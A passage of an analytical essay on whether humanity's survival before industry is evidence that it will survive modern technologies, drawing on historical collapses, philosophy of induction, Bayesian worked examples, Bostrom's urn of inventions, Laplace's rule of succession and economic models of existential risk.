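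Hunters didn't need to kill many animals to have this effect. If they took 30 animals a year from a herd of 1,000 that could grow by at most 2% a year, the herd would die out in about 55 years. In the first year they would kill only 3% of the herd, but births would replace just 20 of the 30, and the gap would widen as the herd shrank. Most predators would starve before the herd died out, which would give it time to recover. People could keep hunting because they also ate plants, fish and smaller game.

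No one had to intend these extinctions, and a decline spread over many generations might have been hard to notice. Pre-industrial tools were dangerous to animals that bred slowly and had no defences against a new kind of hunter, even though the risk of human extinction was low. Humans, by contrast, had long experience of human attackers, and could learn, flee and fight back within a single generation.

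### Recovery after collapse

An existential catastrophe can also be a collapse with no recovery. Pre-industrial states collapsed often, so there are many cases to examine, but whether recovery followed depends on what is supposed to recover.

The Tang state never fully recovered. It pardoned rebel generals and made them governors, who then kept the taxes of some of China's richest provinces. The dynasty survived in weakened form for about 150 years, and The China Project judges that no Chinese state approached its former power or extent for 600 years. Chinese society did much better. Families who fled the fighting settled in the south, where the population and economy grew. Farming, writing and city life continued, and people still knew how to run an empire.

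Luke Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of societal collapse over some 5,000 years, argues that ordinary people were often better off afterwards, because states had taken their grain and labour and farmers could manage without a distant emperor. His evidence includes skeletons showing that people grew taller after the fall of Rome. Such evidence needs careful interpretation, because measurements of later generations leave out those who died in the collapse, and the survivors had more land each. It does show that a society can survive the collapse of its state.

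Neighbours also helped societies recover. Tang armies recaptured both their capitals in 757 with help from the Uyghurs, whose own state was intact. Every pre-industrial collapse was regional, leaving other societies to trade, invade, take in refugees or preserve useful knowledge. These cases are good evidence that people recover from regional collapse, but not that a civilization would recover if every region failed at once. Kemp expects a modern collapse to be much worse than earlier ones.

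### Why these catastrophes could not end humanity

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), divide the path to extinction into three phases. A catastrophe has to start, then grow to a global scale, and finally kill everyone who is left or make it impossible for them to survive in the long run. People can stop it in each phase, through prevention, response and resilience. The probability of extinction from a given danger is

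p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that this catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. A very small value for any one of them makes the whole product very small.

Their examples are mostly modern, but the scheme also fits earlier history. Wars and epidemics started often, so c was small only for the kinds of catastrophe that could have gone furthest. A handful of people could not start a war on the scale of An Lushan's, because swords and bows kill only while someone wields them. An Lushan commanded about 164,000 soldiers, who needed food, pay and a reason to obey. Such a force can turn on its leaders, and three of the rebels' four emperors were killed by their own side.

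Before industry, nobody could design a pathogen. Natural selection favours germs that spread, and a germ that kills its hosts too quickly or too thoroughly runs out of people to infect. Germs that survive for long periods outside a host or live in another species can escape this limit. Plague persists in rodents, which helps to explain how it could kill so many people without dying out itself. But selection never favoured germs for killing every human, and ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that infectious disease contributed to only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008.

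Slow transport kept most catastrophes from becoming global. The Black Death crossed Eurasia but did not reach the Americas or Australia. Armies moved at the speed of horses and supply carts, which gave defenders time to respond. The Tang garrison at Suiyang held out for most of 757 and kept the rebels from reaching the country south of the Yangtze, which remained relatively untouched. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that an epidemic can spread without anyone deciding to spread it, whereas an escalating war depends on people continuing to fight. After 1492, ships carried diseases across the Atlantic, causing one of the largest losses of life on record.

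Even then, people were far from being able to kill everyone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three ways a catastrophe could do so directly. It can affect every place where people could live, travel with people to wherever they are, or involve someone who deliberately hunts down the survivors. No pre-industrial weapon could affect every habitable place. Disease could travel with people, but many communities had little contact with outsiders, and some of those infected recovered. No ruler knew where all the world's people lived or had the means to reach them.

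Most survivors could also feed themselves. *No Place to Hide*, a study of which places would best withstand a global catastrophe, finds that geographic isolation, self-sufficiency in food and decentralization help against many dangers. Much of the pre-industrial world had these features, though not by design. A village that grew its own grain could still plant the next crop after losing its capital, emperor and foreign trade.

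These barriers determine how much we can infer about human behaviour from humanity's survival. Suppose careful people would cause one global catastrophe every 1,000 years, and reckless people one every century. If each catastrophe had a one in a million chance of ending in extinction, careful people would have a 99.999% chance of surviving 10,000 years, and reckless people 99.99%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.0001, so survival is almost no evidence that people were careful. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 100, the figures would be 90% and 37%, and the likelihood ratio would be about 2.5 in favour of carefulness.

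Judging by the historical cases, pre-industrial life was much closer to the first example. The worst catastrophes may have killed a tenth of humanity, but they left whole continents untouched. The wars, massacres and epidemics are better evidence of how careful people were, and in them people repeatedly did great harm with the means they had.

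## Whether the reasons for the low risk still hold

The argument's third premise is that advanced technologies are like the earlier ones in the ways that matter. That is true only if something that kept the earlier risk low still works now that some countries can destroy each other's cities within an hour.

### When a past frequency carries forward

The philosopher David Hume raised the general problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Anyone who predicts from experience assumes that the future will resemble the past. Experience can't prove that assumption, because an appeal to its past success would rely on the same assumption. The problem applies to predicting the sunrise as much as to predicting the effects of new weapons, so it gives no special reason to distrust humanity's record as a guide to future risk.

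The past frequency of an event is a good guide to the future only while its causes persist. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell describes a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. The chicken had plenty of evidence that the man would feed it, but it didn't know why he did. If he was fattening it for the table, each meal gave it more reason to expect another while bringing its death closer.

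Nelson Goodman added a difficulty in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Every emerald examined so far is green. Each is also "grue", Goodman's word for things that are either green and first examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the same observations but predict different colours for emeralds first examined after that date, so we can't choose between them from the observations alone. Goodman thought we should prefer terms that people have long used successfully in predictions.

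The pre-industrial record fits both the regularity that people survive the technologies they invent and the narrower one that people survive technologies too weak to kill them all. The two differ only for technologies strong enough to kill everyone, and no pre-industrial technology was. The narrower regularity is reasonable to use because a weapon's strength affects how many people it kills. This distinguishes it from a contrived category like "grue", which depends on when an emerald is examined even though the date has no effect on its colour. The narrower regularity doesn't predict whether people will survive hydrogen bombs.

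### Weakness, restraint and protection

Before industry, humanity may have avoided destroying itself because people lacked the power to do it, because they were unwilling to, or because institutions and resilience prevented it. Only the last two reasons could still keep the risk low.

All three could be true at once. A footbridge may have stood for a century because its beams are strong, because it has carried only walkers, or both. An engineer can't tell from its age how much the beams contributed, and she needs to know that before she lets a lorry cross.

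The best evidence for protection comes from the industrial age. Beckstead and Ord point out that average income in the United Kingdom rose more than sevenfold over 150 years, while life expectancy doubled from about 40 to 80. Those gains are net of the harm from industrial accidents and unforeseen side effects. Beckstead and Ord allow that good governance may have substantially reduced the risks of the past two centuries, in which case the good record isn't due only to luck or to humanity's limited power to do harm.

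But much of that governance grew out of accidents. Engineers and lawmakers wrote safety rules for steam boilers after explosions killed people. Bostrom contrasts existential risks with the personal, local and endurable global hazards that people have long lived with. A society can learn from a boiler explosion because most of its members survive, but nobody could revise the rules after an extinction. This kind of governance can therefore prevent extinction only if people learn enough from small accidents and near misses beforehand.

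Some of humanity's earlier resilience also remains. People are more numerous and more widely spread than they were before industry, though fewer can feed themselves without trade. The wars and massacres before industry give little evidence of restraint. The best-supported explanation for the low risk is therefore that people were too weak to destroy themselves, and this is the explanation that no longer applies.

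### What survival adds to an even bet

A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether the risk was low because people were weak. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people handle great power safely, and that if they do, they were certain to survive until industry.

Suppose that reckless people were so weak that they would have survived anyway with probability 0.99. By Bayes' rule, the probability that people handle great power safely, given that they survived, is

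0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 50.3%

All of human history before industry moves the estimate by about a quarter of a percentage point. If recklessness could often have been fatal, so that reckless people had only a 0.5 chance of surviving, the same formula would give an estimate of 66.7%.

Suppose, for illustration, that with modern technology safe people face a 0.1% chance of extinction per century and reckless people a 20% chance. Before considering survival, the estimated risk would be about 10%, halfway between the two.

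| Chance that reckless people would have survived until industry | Probability that people handle great power safely | Estimated risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50.3% | 10.0% |
| 0.9 | 52.6% | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 6.7% |
| 0.1 | 90.9% | 1.9% |

Someone who believes the record is very reassuring must therefore believe that our ancestors could easily have destroyed themselves. The history of pre-industrial catastrophes puts the true figure near the top of the table, or above it. If someone is 90% sure that the figure was 0.99 but thinks it might have been 0.5, the average is 0.941. With that average, the record raises the probability of safe handling only to 51.5%.

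The calculation also gives the historical record extra weight by assuming that how people handle great power is a fixed trait, which they would already have shown when they had little power. People who are careful with a little power may or may not stay careful when they gain much more.

### How the means changed

Explosives show the change most clearly. According to *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the first atomic bomb was a thousand times as powerful as other weapons, and hydrogen bombs were a thousand times as powerful as that. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima released as much energy as about 15,000 tonnes of TNT. An American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 released as much as about 15 million tonnes.

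The change was also fast. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that such a bomb might be possible, and American aircraft dropped two six years later. The brief concludes that we can't use historical frequencies to estimate the probability of catastrophes from new technologies, and that we can't learn to handle them by trial and error. Bostrom, Beckstead and Ord are among its authors, so it isn't independent support for what they argue elsewhere.

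Bostrom concludes in a 2013 paper that humanity's long survival gives no strong reason to be confident about the dangers it is now creating, because it has no record of surviving them. This is a claim about missing evidence, so it would still be true if the new dangers turned out to be small.

Another old limit was that natural selection never favoured germs for killing all their hosts. That limit doesn't apply to germs modified in a laboratory. Beckstead and Ord describe how Australian researchers in 2001 modified mousepox, which normally doesn't kill mice, and accidentally raised its fatality rate to 60%, even among mice that were immune to the original virus. Two years later an American team raised it to 100%.

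New technologies may also take fewer people to use. In a case study printed with Beckstead and Ord's chapter, Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh observe that one nation, or even one wealthy individual, could in principle decide to cool the planet by putting sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere. Someone acting alone would not depend, as An Lushan did, on thousands of soldiers continuing to obey.

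The philosopher Hans Jonas thought modern technology had changed human action so deeply that ethics would have to change too. Jonas (1972), in *Technology and Responsibility*, begins with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that praises human cleverness. People plough the earth and net the fish of the sea, but neither the earth nor the sea is ever exhausted. On this older view, people could ruin a city but could not damage nature as a whole. Jonas argues that modern technology affects the whole biosphere, sometimes irreversibly. Its effects also accumulate, so each generation acts in conditions that no earlier one faced, where "the lessons of experience are powerless". He adds that our power to act has outgrown our ability to predict the consequences.

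Jonas's picture of the past is too comfortable, though he says he is describing human inroads into nature as people themselves saw them. Hunters with spears had already helped to wipe out most of the largest land mammals, and that harm was irreversible and cumulative. The extinctions fit his worry about prediction fairly well, since the hunters probably did not foresee them. They show that people's power exceeded their foresight long before industry, and the harm this can cause has since grown.

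In *Risk and Responsibility*, the sociologist Giddens (1999) makes a related distinction between external and manufactured risk. External risks strike individuals unexpectedly, but they occur regularly enough across a whole population for insurers to price them. Manufactured risks come from the progress of science and technology, and people have very little historical experience of them. When mad cow disease spread through British herds, for example, there were no actuarial data for estimating how dangerous it was to eat beef.

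Giddens writes that life in the Middle Ages was hazardous, and that a society preoccupied with risk is not necessarily more dangerous. He also describes a difficulty in learning from past warnings. If governments frighten people into changing their behaviour and a disease then spreads less than predicted, the public may accuse them of scaremongering. A good outcome can mean either that the danger was never serious or that the warning worked. The low risk of self-destruction before industry is ambiguous in a similar way, since people may have been too weak to destroy themselves or something may have protected them.

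### Whether defences kept pace

Those who think the historical record still applies can reply that this account exaggerates how much has changed. Destructive capacity grew for thousands of years, from spears to bows to cannon, and people adapted at every stage. Engineers built low, thick walls to withstand cannon fire. Cities used quarantine to contain plague, and doctors later added vaccines and antibiotics. If power and protection have always grown together, today's technologies continue a pattern that people already know how to handle. Steinhardt's list of large catastrophes gives this some support, since he found no clear change in their rate between 1500 and 1900, even though firearms and artillery improved greatly.

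Even the atomic bomb looks less abrupt by some measures. The area a blast destroys grows roughly as its energy to the power of two-thirds, so a blast with a thousand times the energy destroys about a hundred times the area. In one night in March 1945, American bombers killed perhaps 100,000 people in Tokyo with incendiaries, a toll comparable to Hiroshima's. That raid took nearly 300 aircraft, while the attack on Hiroshima took one bomber and its escorts. The few atomic bombs that existed in 1945 could not have killed everyone. The means to threaten civilization came over the next two decades, with thousands of warheads and long-range missiles.

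This is a good reply to the view that everything changed suddenly, but it doesn't save the third premise, because gradual growth can still cross a threshold. A toddler grows by a fraction of a millimetre a day, and eventually she can reach the medicine cupboard. Her parents can't infer that she will leave the pills alone from the three years when she couldn't reach them.

The evidence on whether defences will keep up is mixed. The team that made mousepox fatal to every mouse also found treatments that protected mice from it. Other researchers altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass between ferrets through the air. Supporters said this work would help with vaccines and disease surveillance. According to Beckstead and Ord, opponents replied that it did little for vaccines and that samples take too long to collect and sequence for it to help much with surveillance. The main defence against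 nuclear weapons is deterrence, which is a form of restraint because it cannot stop missiles and works only if the other side chooses not to fire them.

### Whether a claim about our own time starts from a low prior

Another reply is that people in every age think they live at a turning point. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "We live during the hinge of history" and that humanity will be past its most dangerous period if it acts wisely in the next few centuries. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argues that this is probably false. He asks when a person could do the most good by spending resources rather than saving them for later. If humanity has a long future, there are so many candidate times that the chance of ours being the best is tiny before we look at any evidence. If humanity lasted another million years, for example, a century drawn at random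 would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the most influential.

MacAskill also argues that people have gained more power to shape the future as their knowledge has grown, so we should expect later people to have more of it than we do. He accepts that the present is unusual in some ways, since humanity still lives on one planet and its economy is growing much faster than it can for long. At 2% growth a year, the economy would be about 10^86 times larger after 10,000 years. He thinks such facts raise the probability that ours is the most influential time, but not enough to overcome the low prior probability.

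In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, the philosopher Mogensen (2022) disputes both of MacAskill's arguments and finds his definition of influence ambiguous in important ways. Ben Snodin's forum post *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* complains that MacAskill says too little about how to choose the prior and gives no numbers for it. Snodin is also puzzled that MacAskill sets aside how future extinction risks affect the influence of people alive today.

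The choice of prior matters a great deal. Drawing a century at random from a million-year future assumes that humanity will last that long. At a constant risk of 20% a century, humanity could expect only about four more centuries, so anyone who assumes 10,000 has already assumed that the risk is low or soon will be. A random draw also treats early and late centuries alike. A species acquires the means to destroy itself for the first time only once, probably fairly early in its technological history, so an early century should get a larger share of the prior than a late one.

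More importantly, a critic of the third premise has to show only that the risk from human activity is higher now than it was before industry, not that we live at the hinge of history. This century might be less dangerous than later ones and still be far more dangerous than the Bronze Age. Nobody demands extraordinary evidence that the world's population is larger today than ever before, because a quantity that has been growing is usually highest at the latest date. MacAskill's argument from the trend helps the critic, because if people's power to shape the future keeps rising, the low risk they posed to themselves when they had less power is a poor guide to the risk when they have more.

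His low prior is a reason to ask for strong evidence before accepting the bolder claim that this is the one century in which everything will be decided, but it doesn't justify assuming that the risk of self-destruction is still as low as it was in the Stone Age.

### Whether a period of high risk would be brief

Many people who think the risk is high also expect it to fall. They call the present a "time of perils", the astronomer Carl Sagan's phrase, and hope that humanity will be safe after a few dangerous centuries. The philosopher Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall (*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, 2022).

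He starts from a model in which every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which equals the value of only four centuries if the risk is 20% a century, but 999 centuries if it is 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk alone by a tenth adds a tenth of a century's value, whatever r is. So people who believe in a high and lasting risk can't easily claim that reducing it has astronomical value.

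They can claim it if safety is near. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century afterwards, the same cut is worth about 16 centuries. If the danger lasts 20 centuries, the cut is worth only about 0.4 centuries, because humanity's chance of surviving until safety falls from 64% to about 1%.

Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting safety. One is that humanity will grow wiser. He thinks Sagan and Ord give too few details about this, and he considers particular virtues, such as unity. A country with 5% of the world's people that came to care about everyone would have twenty times as many people to protect, but the optimists need risk to fall by much more than a factor of twenty. Thorstad says that many countries have at least 5%. Only China and India do, but his argument still holds for the United States, which has about 4% and so a factor of about 24.

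He considers an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner the best of the three. In it, the hazard rate at a given time is

δ × C^ε × H^(−β)

where C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of safety measures, and δ, ε and β are constants. If ε and β are both 1, doubling consumption doubles the risk and doubling safety halves it. As people grow richer, each extra purchase adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so a sensible society moves workers from consumption into safety. The risk climbs, peaks and then falls towards zero.

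Thorstad objects that the dangers pessimists worry about most, those from AI and engineered pathogens, come from technology and not from consumption. Safety research can also create dangers. A spacecraft that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could push one towards it, so some leading pessimists oppose deflection research. This is also a reason to doubt that defences will always keep pace with new dangers. Finally, the model assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would prefer others to pay and politicians face elections every few years.

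The remaining hope is that people will settle other planets. That would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but even the pessimists think natural hazards are a very small part of the total risk.

These objections are persuasive, but they weaken only the pessimists' claim that the danger will be brief, not the third premise. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that the risk is high now, and he notes that future technology will probably far exceed our own. On the pessimists' own reasoning, that suggests the risk will keep rising. The bleakness of a permanently high risk is no reason to doubt the initial rise, since most species that ever lived are extinct.

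### What people did with the means they had

The record might be alarming, rather than reassuring or merely uninformative. If weakness was the main thing that kept people from destroying humanity, we can look at how they treated smaller targets that they were strong enough to destroy.

Conquerors had the means to destroy cities and whole peoples, and sometimes did. *Endgame Philosophy* criticises Bostrom for dating human-made existential risk from 1945, and research on existential risk for largely ignoring the study of genocide. The date is defensible if the subject is the whole species. But the history of genocide still matters for estimating that risk, because it is some of the best evidence about how people use overwhelming power over others.

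The pattern continued with industrial weapons. Germany released chlorine gas at Ypres in 1915, and its enemies soon used gas too. The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped one on Hiroshima three weeks later. Beckstead and Ord think the historical evidence on human-made risks tentatively suggests danger, mainly because the world has come so close to nuclear war.

Conduct like this can outweigh survival in the two-hypothesis calculation. Suppose that such a history of violence is three times as probable if people do not handle great power safely as if they do. Survival had raised the probability of safe handling from 50% to 50.3%, and accounting for the violence lowers it to about 25%. The factor of three is a guess, but even a factor of 1.02 would cancel the increase from survival.

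The right size for the factor is hard to judge because the violent cases are the ones people remember. Germany developed nerve agents before and during the Second World War but did not use them on the battlefield, probably because it feared retaliation after gas had hurt both sides in the previous war. Conquerors who destroyed a city usually expected to go home afterwards, and hardly anyone in the record faced a choice that would have killed their own side too. The history is strong evidence that people will use terrible weapons on those who can't hit back. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would use one that would kill everybody, and it offers little evidence about accidents, where good intentions may not help.

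### Whether intelligence itself is the danger

Klotz (2026) makes a biological case for the pessimistic reading in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, arguing that general intelligence, the ability to solve many kinds of problems, may be the only survival strategy that creates existential threats to its own species. Horseshoe crabs have survived for about 450 million years, through several mass extinctions, without endangering themselves, while humans have existed for about 300,000 years and can already threaten their own survival. By Klotz's count, humans took 290,000 years to develop farming and only another 10,000 to build nuclear weapons. He calls the danger a structural consequence of intelligence, because people can use the same understanding to cure diseases or to create them, and he thinks that even a well-aligned artificial general intelligence would have the same problem.

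The comparison with horseshoe crabs is weaker than it looks. Klotz picks lineages that lasted, but many species without general intelligence died out. He also compares a whole group of related species with a single species, which makes the human record look shorter. To learn whether intelligence shortens a species' life, we would want to see how many intelligent species out of a large sample destroyed themselves, but we have only one, and it is still alive. Klotz cites a study in which larger-brained mammals faced a higher risk of extinction, but the study's explanation is that they breed slowly, which has nothing to do with weapons.

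It is also unclear whether only intelligent species endanger themselves. In 1944 the US Coast Guard put 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island, off Alaska. The herd grew to about 6,000, stripped the lichen it depended on in winter, and collapsed to 42 after one hard winter. The oxygen that cyanobacteria added to the atmosphere, for which Klotz praises them, was poisonous to much of the life of the time and may have helped to set off a severe ice age. Humans seem special in the range of ways they could harm themselves and the speed at which they find new ones.

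His dates also better fit the explanation that the risk was low because people were too weak to destroy themselves. If general intelligence were enough to endanger a species, people would have been in danger for most of the past 300,000 years, and as far as anyone can tell they were not. Their brains changed little between the first farms and the first reactors, but their destructive capacity grew as they built up knowledge. This leaves open how often a species with such knowledge would use it to destroy itself.

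Klotz is more careful in his conclusions than in his title. He says that 300,000 years is far too short to judge intelligence as a long-term strategy, and that the question is at least open. He also makes the stronger suggestion that intelligence may lower a species' chances of survival overall. Supporting that would require evidence from after a species gains the power to destroy itself, and humans have had that power for less than a century.

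## Counting inventions that did no lasting harm

One can also make the argument by counting inventions instead of years, as Caplan does with his million lucky escapes. How reassuring this record is depends on which inventions count as trials and whether past inventions resemble future ones.

### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mix harm with benefit. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent anything.

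Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far. Bostrom says that people have "just been lucky", since they have not been especially careful about what they invent. But avoiding a black ball took luck only if there was a real chance of drawing one. If the urn holds few or none, careless people would have done as well as careful ones. Bostrom leaves open whether the urn holds any, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

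Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb, which could have been much easier to make. In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". This annoyed Szilard so much that he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough, a scenario he calls "easy nukes".

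Szilard could not have kept the secret for long. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the idea. If the government had banned nuclear physics, the dismissed students would have wondered what it was hiding, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would also have found it. The police could not have collected all the world's glass, metal and batteries either. In any large population, a few people would destroy a city out of hatred, for ransom or to see what happened, so hundreds of cities might have been destroyed.

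Bostrom describes two ways this could have ended. In the optimistic one, people abandon their cities and live under constant surveillance, without glass or electricity. In the pessimistic one, civil wars go on until nobody can build a bomb any more, and the danger returns once people relearn how to make glass.

Nobody in 1933 could have learned from earlier inventions how hard a nuclear bomb would be to build, because that depended on facts about uranium that physicists had not yet discovered. The thought experiment is less useful for estimating how likely a black ball is, because physicists now know that a battery could never have set off a nuclear explosion.

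Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, it is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless policing and global governance become far stronger. He counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15% of the world's people or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. A black ball could therefore cause a global catastrophe that is not existential.

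Inventions may have devastated some smaller groups, even though none has destroyed humanity as a whole. Bostrom says that European ocean-going ships could count as a black ball for the Indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, although other people had invented them. He also cites Jared Diamond's view that the people of Easter Island cut down their forests and their society then collapsed. Many archaeologists dispute this. Other species may also have drawn black balls, if evolutionary adaptations count as inventions. For example, some flowering plants may have gone extinct because they switched to fertilizing themselves.

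### The rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Suppose each draw has the same unknown probability of being ruinous, and that every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at the start. After n harmless draws, the chance that the next one is ruinous is

1/(n + 2)

To get the chance for several more draws, we first find the chance that they are all harmless. The next draw is harmless with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). If it is, the run is one longer, so the draw after that is harmless with probability (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. When we multiply these fractions together, nearly everything cancels and leaves (n + 1)/(n + k + 1) for k draws. The chance of at least one ruinous draw among the next k is therefore

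k/(n + k + 1)

After 1,000 harmless inventions, the chance of ruin within the next 100 is 100/1,101, or about 9%. Suppose we count only technologies that could kill most people, and there have been two so far, perhaps hydrogen bombs and engineered pathogens. Then the next such technology has a 25% chance of being ruinous, and there is a 50% chance that at least one of the next three will be.

Laplace's starting assumption is strange for inventions because it implies a 50% chance, before any evidence, that most inventions destroy civilization. It also gives no weight to the possibility that the urn has no black balls, so ruin becomes certain if people keep drawing long enough. A commenter in a forum discussion headed *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* similarly complains that the urn itself makes devastation look inevitable, though Bostrom doesn't claim that it is.

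We can correct this by giving half the prior probability to "there are no black balls" and spreading the other half evenly as before. If there are no black balls, n harmless draws were certain. If there may be some, the probability of n harmless draws averages 1/(n + 1). By Bayes' rule, the probability that there are no black balls is then

1 / (1 + 1/(n + 1)) = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

This is 99.9% after 1,000 harmless draws and 75% after two.

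| Harmless draws so far | Chance of ruin in the next 100, Laplace's prior | Probability of no black balls, half-and-half prior | Chance of ruin in the next 100, half-and-half prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9% | 99.9% | 0.009% |
| 100 | 50% | 99% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 90% | 92% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 97% | 75% | 24% |

In the top row, changing the prior cuts the risk about a thousandfold, from 9% to roughly 1 in 11,000, on the same evidence. Someone who starts out thinking there may well be no black balls will find 1,000 harmless inventions very reassuring. But if only two of the past inventions count, even that person should put the risk from the next 100 technologies at 24%.

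The right count depends on what we know about the next invention. Suppose that 2 of the 1,000 past inventions could have killed most people. Under a version of Laplace's rule, the chance that the next invention is that powerful is 3/1,002, or 0.3%. If it is, the chance that it is ruinous is 25%. The chance of ruin from an invention we know nothing about is the product of the two, or about 1 in 1,300. Once we learn that the invention could kill most people, the estimate rises to 1 in 4. The other 998 inventions are good evidence that most inventions are less powerful than this, but they don't help us estimate the risk from one we already know is this powerful.

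### Why the order of inventions matters

Laplace's rule works only if the draws are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter. Inventions don't meet this condition, partly because later ones tend to be more powerful, so a sample that runs from the needle to the steam engine is drawn from the less powerful ones.

*Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a sceptical reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, questions whether the danger is growing in this way. People often claim that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or computers, but the post's author had not seen a data series showing this for any of them. It is fair to ask for such data. The evidence of growing destructive power is much better for governments, which went from ordinary explosives to hydrogen bombs, than for lone attackers, who are the main danger in the "easy nukes" scenario.

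Inventions also build on one another, so people have to reach some technologies before others. No society is likely to use both jet planes and flint axes, for example. Bostrom acknowledges this by adding strings between some of the balls and making the urn a long tube.

What a harmless run can show depends on how the balls are arranged in the urn. Suppose an urn holds 1,000 balls, one of them black, and people have drawn 900 harmless ones. If the balls were well mixed, the chance of getting this far was only 10%. If the black ball was always going to be among the last 100, the run was certain, as it would have been with no black ball. The 900 harmless draws are therefore evidence against a well-mixed urn with a black ball, but they don't help us choose between an urn with no black ball and one with a black ball near the bottom.

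A new invention can also change how dangerous an old one is. Bostrom mentions laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that could make bomb material easier to produce. Submarines that carry nuclear missiles make nuclear weapons less dangerous, because a country that expects retaliation from the sea has less reason to strike first. If someone found an easy way to track the submarines, nuclear weapons would become more dangerous again.

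The physicist Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, makes a similar point about "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap instructions that a small group could follow to do catastrophic damage. Whether something is such a recipe depends partly on its surroundings, since a germ that kills one population may do nothing to an immune one. It also depends on the order of discovery, such as whether a country builds a missile shield before or after several of its rivals have long-range missiles. Nielsen thinks there may be "dominant" recipes that are extremely hard to defend against in any surroundings.

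A harmless result is therefore provisional. The needle has been harmless since people invented it, but nuclear weapons could still do lasting harm, so it is too early to count them as a success after 81 years.

### Antidotes and the speed of invention

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay written in reply to Bostrom, argues for optimism on the grounds that a later technology can disarm an earlier one. For example, vaccines, better protective equipment or genetic improvements to the immune system might work against an engineered germ. The essay supposes that every black ball has an antidote somewhere in the urn. On that assumption, people are in danger only while they have a black ball without its antidote, so they should draw many balls at once, and quickly.

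Antidotes alone do not guarantee much safety. Suppose an urn of 100 balls contains one black ball and its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the antidote has a 50% chance of coming out first. If they draw ten at a time, the two may also come out together, which raises the chance of safety to about 55%. If the urn has ten black balls, each with its own antidote, and people draw one ball at a time, the chance that every antidote comes out before its black ball is only 1 in 1,024. Drawing more balls at a time therefore helps only a little if a black ball does its damage at once.

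The argument is stronger if the damage takes time. If people invent everything twice as fast, a dangerous technology that would have gone 40 years without an antidote goes only 20. But an antidote protects people only after it is deployed, and a vaccine has to reach billions of people, while a germ may need only one release. We could define an antidote as something cheap and powerful enough to work in time, but then it is much less obvious that every black ball has one.

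The essay argues that every black ball almost certainly has a white ball that counters it, because it estimates that there is at most about one black ball for every 500 million white ones. Under Laplace's rule, an estimate that low would require about 500 million harmless draws, nearly all of which would be minor inventions such as a new kind of hinge. Even if black balls are that rare, a huge number of white balls doesn't guarantee that any of them counters a particular black one.

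*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes a more careful case for speed. It begins with a model in which the hazard rate depends on the level of technology. The cumulative hazard from each level is its yearly risk multiplied by the number of years people spend there. A level with a risk of 0.2% a year contributes a cumulative hazard of 0.1 if it lasts 50 years, but 0.05 if people pass through it in 25.

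In this model, catastrophe is certain at any speed of development if the yearly risk never falls towards zero. If the risk falls fast enough, developing faster means reaching safety with less total risk along the way. Stopping is the worst choice in the long run, because the yearly risk then stays at the same level forever. At 0.1% a year, for example, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is 37%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then let society buy safety. The hazard rate becomes

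δ = δ₀ × A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people keep instead of giving up for safety, and δ₀, α and β are positive constants. As in the earlier draft that Thorstad criticised, people buy more safety as they grow richer. The danger now comes directly from technology instead of consumption, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the new model withstands his criticism.

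In the illustration, the dangerous period starts in 1949, the risk reaches about 0.1% a year today, and it peaks around the middle of this century before falling. Humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap forward in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. These figures are not a forecast, because some of the inputs were chosen to make the graph clear.

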